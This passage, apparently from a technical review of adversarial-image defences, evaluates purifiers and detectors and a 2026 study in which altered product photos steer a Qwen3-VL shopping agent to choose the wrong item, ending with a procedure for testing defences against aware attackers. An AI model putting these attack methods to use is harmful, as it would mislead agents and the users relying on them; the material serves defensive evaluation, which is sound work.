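The first score doesn't determine the second. If every clean image had the same independent 10% chance of an error on each attempt, DiffPure would get only 35% of them right all ten times. The measured share is 73.7%, so the errors must be concentrated on certain images. An attacker who finds those images can cause an error by resubmitting them unaltered.

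The score that matters depends on how the system is used. An attacker who needs only one success benefits from retrying, unless the service limits retries. A system that purifies several copies of an input and takes a vote depends less on any single random draw, so a tester should apply the same vote when measuring the system.

*FlowPure* concludes that none of the tested purifiers is practical against an attacker with full access, and argues that research should focus more on attackers who don't know about the purifier. That focus is reasonable for a private system that few people have a reason to study, but riskier for a defence that has public code or protects something valuable. FlowPure's own detector had a near-perfect AUC for PGD attacks, but it was tested only against unaware attackers.

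### Retraining the detector

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper tried to fix the detector by training it on adaptive attacks in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024). Their method, RADAR, repeatedly attacks the classifier and the current detector together, then trains the detector on the results. They tested six types of network on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and 50 ImageNet classes, with pixel changes of up to 16/255.

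Before this training, every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD. Against the attack from Bryniarski and colleagues, most had an AUC of 0.00, meaning they scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. After training, nearly all AUCs were 0.94 or higher, and no more than 6% of adaptive attacks succeeded at a 5% false positive rate. For four of the six network types, the success rate was zero on all three datasets.

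This is a large improvement against that attack, but the test probably overstates it. When Lapid and colleagues reduced the limit on pixel changes, the attack's success rates rose, reaching 17% in one case. A limit of 16/255 allows every change that a smaller limit does, so the near-zero rates at 16/255 can't all be worst cases, and the attack must have failed to find smaller changes that would have worked.

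Tramèr's theorem gives another reason to doubt the best CIFAR-10 results. They would imply a classifier with nearly 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best adversarially trained network in the DAD comparison reached 63%.

Lapid and colleagues used closely related attacks for training and testing, so a different attack might succeed more often. They also say there is no trade-off with clean accuracy because the classifier doesn't change. But at a 5% false positive rate, the complete system would discard one clean image in 20. Adding a recovery step could save many of those images, but it would also give an attacker the second route, which RADAR's training doesn't cover.

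### Purification for AI agents

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues compared unaware and aware attackers on a more current task. Their agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text, to choose a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product, by up to 64/255, to make the agent choose it. The changes are visible, but people could still recognise the products. With no defence, at least one of eight prepared attacks succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

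DC purifies every page in full and never decides whether a page is clean. Its mask, which can be mistaken for a detector, only sets how much noise each part of the page gets. DC ranks the parts by how strongly the model's image-processing layers respond to them, then adds stronger noise to the top 15% and weaker noise to the rest. The table shows results for different masks. The attacked column gives accuracy against the most harmful of the prepared attacks on each page.

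| Treatment | Clean pages | Attacked pages, unaware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise everywhere | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| Strong noise on the selected 15%, weaker elsewhere | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Weaker noise everywhere | 90.25% | 84.2% |

The undefended agent gets 93.0% of clean pages right, so treating the whole page strongly lowers accuracy by 11.5 points. Limiting the strong treatment to 15% of the page avoids most of this loss, but so does using weaker noise on the whole page without a mask. The 3.3-point difference between the last two rows on attacked pages could be due to chance, and it was only 1.6 points on a larger set of new pages. These results are not good evidence that selecting an area helps.

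Estimating the strength of an attack didn't help either. SSNI, which sets the noise level for each image from its score norm, hardly changed that level in response to smooth perturbations. Even against an attacker who knew about neither method, SSNI scored 56.7% on attacked pages, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy scored 75.0%.

Lin and colleagues then let the attacker optimise through the whole defence on each of the 60 pages:

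| Defence | Points lost on clean pages | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| One noise level everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Simple random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The first two rows show how testing only against unaware attackers can lead a builder to the wrong choice. Extra noise outside the mask lowers accuracy on clean pages by 2.3 points and raises it by only 1.7 points on pages attacked by the unaware attacker, so it helps overall only if more than about 57% of pages are attacked. Against the aware attacker, it raises accuracy by 23.3 points, so it helps overall once more than about 9% of pages are attacked.

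Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these accuracies are upper limits. On 20 pages, running one form of the attack three times as long and adding a restart lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for the purifier with one noise level and by 2.5 points for DC. The main test used only 60 pages, so DC's true accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, given sampling error alone, though it measured 57.5%.

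### A test procedure

A tester can use the following steps to estimate a gated pipeline's worst-case accuracy:

1. **Fix the system and the rules.** Set the threshold in advance, as before. State the size limit, what the attacker knows, and how many times the attacker may submit the same input. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, so that readers can compare detectors.
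2. **Attack the classifier alone.** This gives the usual result for an unaware attacker. Keep the failed attempts, since recovery may turn some of them into errors.
3. **Attack the detector alone.** Try to make attacked inputs pass, and separately try to make harmless inputs trigger the alarm. Record how much accuracy and computing time the provoked alarms cost.
4. **Attack the recovery step alone.** Run it on every input, as if there were no detector. Use gradients through the actual recovery process where possible, and average over its random choices.
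5. **Attack both parts jointly, once for each route.** In one attack, look for inputs that pass the detector with a wrong label. In the other, look for inputs that the detector flags and the recovery step gets wrong.
6. **Check that the attacks work properly.** Accuracy shouldn't rise when the attacker gets a larger size limit or more time. If it does, carry the successful smaller attacks over to the larger limit and improve the search. Try a different objective before concluding that a defence is robust.
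7. **Report the worst result for each input.** Run the clean input and every altered version from steps 2 to 5 through the complete pipeline, with the permitted number of submissions. Count the input as correct only if every answer is correct. Publish the results for individual inputs and the code, so that others can add a stronger attack and recalculate the score.
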